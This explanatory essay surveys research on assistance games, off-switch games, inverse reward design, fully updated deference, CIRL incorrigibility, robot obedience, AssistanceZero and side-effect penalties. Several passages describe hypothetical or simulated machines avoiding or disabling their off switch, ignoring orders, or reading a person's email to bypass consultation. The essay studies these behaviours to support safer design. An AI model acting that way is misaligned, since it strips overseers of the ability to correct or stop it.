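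Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. As with the triage question, waiting helps because Robbie learns from Harriet's decision whether the booking is a good idea. This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched Robbie off, Robbie would learn nothing about the room, so it would have good reason to prevent that.

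People also make mistakes. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability ε, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε, which is more than 10 only if ε is below about 31%. The limit is much stricter if Robbie is more confident:

| Robbie's range for U | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting if Harriet never errs | Error rate above which Robbie should not wait |
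|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or the person is more perceptive. If it is confident in its guess and its supervisor is unreliable, it should go ahead. People sometimes want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

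*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates its value from that. If the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about that value.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. A robot that has no idea what Harriet likes would not know which hotel to suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

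### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Designers usually write down an objective, and it would be wasteful to ignore it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only those kinds of ground. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about and her reward function doesn't penalize.

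A robot that took the reward function literally would drive into the lava. But Alice's tests would have gone equally well with any reward for lava, high or low, so they say nothing about what she thinks of it. Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behavior in the tests:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V).

V is the true reward the robot would earn in the test environment by following the written reward function. β describes how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot combines this formula with a prior over true reward functions to get a probability for each one. For anything missing from the tests, these probabilities stay spread over many possible rewards.

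Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot handle its uncertainty by sampling plausible reward functions and choosing the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. On test maps with 5% lava, it reliably avoided the lava when it could recognize types of ground directly. It also did better than a literal robot when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, but it hit lava more often when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target.

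The same reasoning applies to error costs. Suppose a hospital sets a cost ratio of 10 after testing a triage system only on adults. The test results would have been the same whether the hospital wanted a ratio of 10, 50 or 200 for children. For a child with a 1% risk, a referral has an expected cost of 0.99, while sending the child home has an expected cost of 0.1, 0.5 or 2, depending on the ratio. The average of those three is about 0.87, which is less than 0.99, so a system that used the average would send the child home. A system that planned for the worst case would refer the child.

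Planning for the worst case depends heavily on which possibilities the designer includes. If an unnecessary referral might also be five times as bad for a child as for an adult, the worst case for referring rises to 4.95 and the cautious system sends the child home. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They also had to choose a reference point for comparing rewards, because adding a constant to a feature can change worst-case planning, though it doesn't affect ordinary planning. They expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, still needs a prior over true rewards and a designer whose written reward works fairly well in the tests.

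### What happens when the machine becomes confident

The table for Robbie shows the main weakness of relying on uncertainty. As Robbie learns about Harriet, its range for U narrows and it has less reason to consult her. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it acts on its best estimate of their goals and has no reason to let them correct it.

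Shah replies that this is a problem only if the machine's beliefs are wrong. A machine that started with reasonable beliefs and learned everything it could would know that people do not want to die, and acting on its best estimate would lead to good results. This seems right, but people mostly want an off switch for when the machine is wrong.

A machine can be uncertain about some questions and still be wrong about a more important one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips and is unsure only about which color people like best. Similarly, a triage system might consider every cost ratio from 1 to 100 but assume the same ratio applies to all patients. Asking more patients would make it more confident about a single ratio, but it would never learn that frail and healthy patients need different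 ratios.

Russell's answer in *Human Compatible*, as Shah summarizes it, is that a machine should never give any possibility a probability of zero. It could begin with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when those fail to explain people's behavior. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation, and it is unclear how it would handle preferences that change over time. A small probability of harm may also not be enough to justify consulting a person. Suppose Robbie is 99.9% sure that the booking is worth 10 and gives a 0.1% chance to its being worth −100. It should consult Harriet only if she makes mistakes less than about 1% of the time.

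Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have the same effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In the example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at 54. That machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it values both possible outcomes above 1. A loss of 50 therefore happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, which is too little to make up for this, so the person loses on average.

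Adding an off switch does not help if the faulty machine can decide whether to obey it. If the programmers instead force the machine to obey, the person can order the safe action and switch off any machine that does something else. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal while avoiding the switch, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tried giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, and found that even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch made the machine avoid it.

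Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small piece of code that engineers have verified. This is a strong argument against relying on uncertainty alone, since people need the switch most when the rest of the design has failed. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down properly under certain demanding conditions. For example, the person must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed, and the machine must know what the person has observed.

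The off-switch game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. If Robbie could learn Harriet's preferences from her email, it could disable the switch, read the email and get the full 18 without her. Shah considers a version in which the robot disables the switch and then does nothing until it understands what the person wants. He finds this unattractive but hardly catastrophic, provided the robot's beliefs are sound.

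### When to disobey

A system that learns people's preferences may also be right to disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If the person makes occasional random mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

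The result can reverse when the robot's model omits a relevant feature. Suppose a doctor orders a referral for a low-risk patient because the patient lives alone, but the triage system has no information about living arrangements. The system may treat the order as a mistake and ignore it. Milli and colleagues found that robots with such omissions disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

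They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. A robot using one method of inference almost always obeys a first order when its model is adequate. So if it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others.

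Alex Turner, who writes the blog TurnTrout, doubts more broadly that designers will get every component of the approach right enough. It needs an adequate prior over preferences and a good model of human mistakes, which behavior alone cannot supply. It also needs a reliable way to identify the person whose preferences count. Turner considers it more robust for a machine to predict how a person would rate each action after careful thought, and then take the action with the highest predicted rating. These predictions could still be wrong, but he expects the errors to be less dangerous.

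### A larger test

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested them in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

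PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. The assistant trained with it learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't yet know the plan usually places blocks wrongly. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm adapted from the game-playing system AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose what to do.

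Training required a simulated person. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at a realistic speed. They then compared three assistants on 1,000 houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Building actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
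| None | n/a | 245 |
| Trained to predict what people do | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when a person removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed others.

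This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully when it is very uncertain about a goal, but weaker evidence about error costs, because the researchers fixed those in advance. The assistant had to infer which house the person wanted, but the penalty was the same for every wrong block, and the players could undo any mistake. The study also had no full comparison with RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to this task.

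They suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the task. The judge would still need a way to weigh one error against another.

Training also has no general guarantee of finding the best solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best pair of policies is intractable in general, and develops learning methods for a narrower class of games based on communication.

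### Penalizing side effects

A designer could also try to prevent costly errors without inferring what people want. Many serious errors, such as breaking equipment, make a wide range of goals harder to achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. Alongside its main reward function R, the machine receives a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one it learns Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could collect after taking action a in state s if it then pursued only that function. It then maximizes

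R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so the penalty measures how much an action changes the machine's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units don't affect the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a hospital robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. A quick route has a reward of 1 but breaks some equipment, which lowers the three values to 4, 1 and 3. The penalty is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, or 0.6 after dividing by 20, the sum of the original values. A slower route has a reward of 0.9 and a scaled penalty of only 0.05. Each route's score is its reward minus λ times its scaled penalty. If λ is 0.67, the quick route scores about 0.60 and the slow one about 0.87, so the robot takes the slow route. If λ is 0.1, the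 scores are 0.94 and about 0.90, so the robot takes the quick route and breaks the equipment. The two routes score the same when λ is about 0.18, and the robot takes the slow route at any higher value.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, for example, a robot could permanently push a crate into a corner, and in another it could bump into a person. With 30 random auxiliary functions, the full method avoided the side effect in all five worlds, while an ordinary reinforcement learner caused it in three. In the crate world, a simpler version needed only five such functions. None of the functions described the side effect, which supports the idea that the same actions tend to damage many different goals.

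The results depended on several other choices by the designers:

| Choice | What went wrong with the alternative |
|---|---|
| Compare each action with doing nothing at that step | A robot that compared the world with its starting state interfered with a pallet that was already moving. One that compared it with a world where it had never acted rescued a vase, collected the reward and put the vase back where it would break. |
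| Penalize gains in ability as well as losses | A robot that penalized only losses disabled its off switch, because staying on made it more able to pursue its goals. |
| Look several steps ahead | A robot that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because most of the effect came later. |
| Keep λ at or below 1 | With a higher λ, the robot never finished its task, because finishing ended its ability to pursue anything else. |

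*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticizes the original method for offering no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often violations occur. Its own method adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but must decide which outcomes are undesirable and what rate is acceptable.

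For a triage system, the choice of baseline matters most because the baseline action always has a penalty of zero. If the baseline is sending a patient home, the method may discourage unnecessary referrals but adds no penalty for a missed emergency. The designer could instead make referral the baseline, and the method would then penalize sending patients home.
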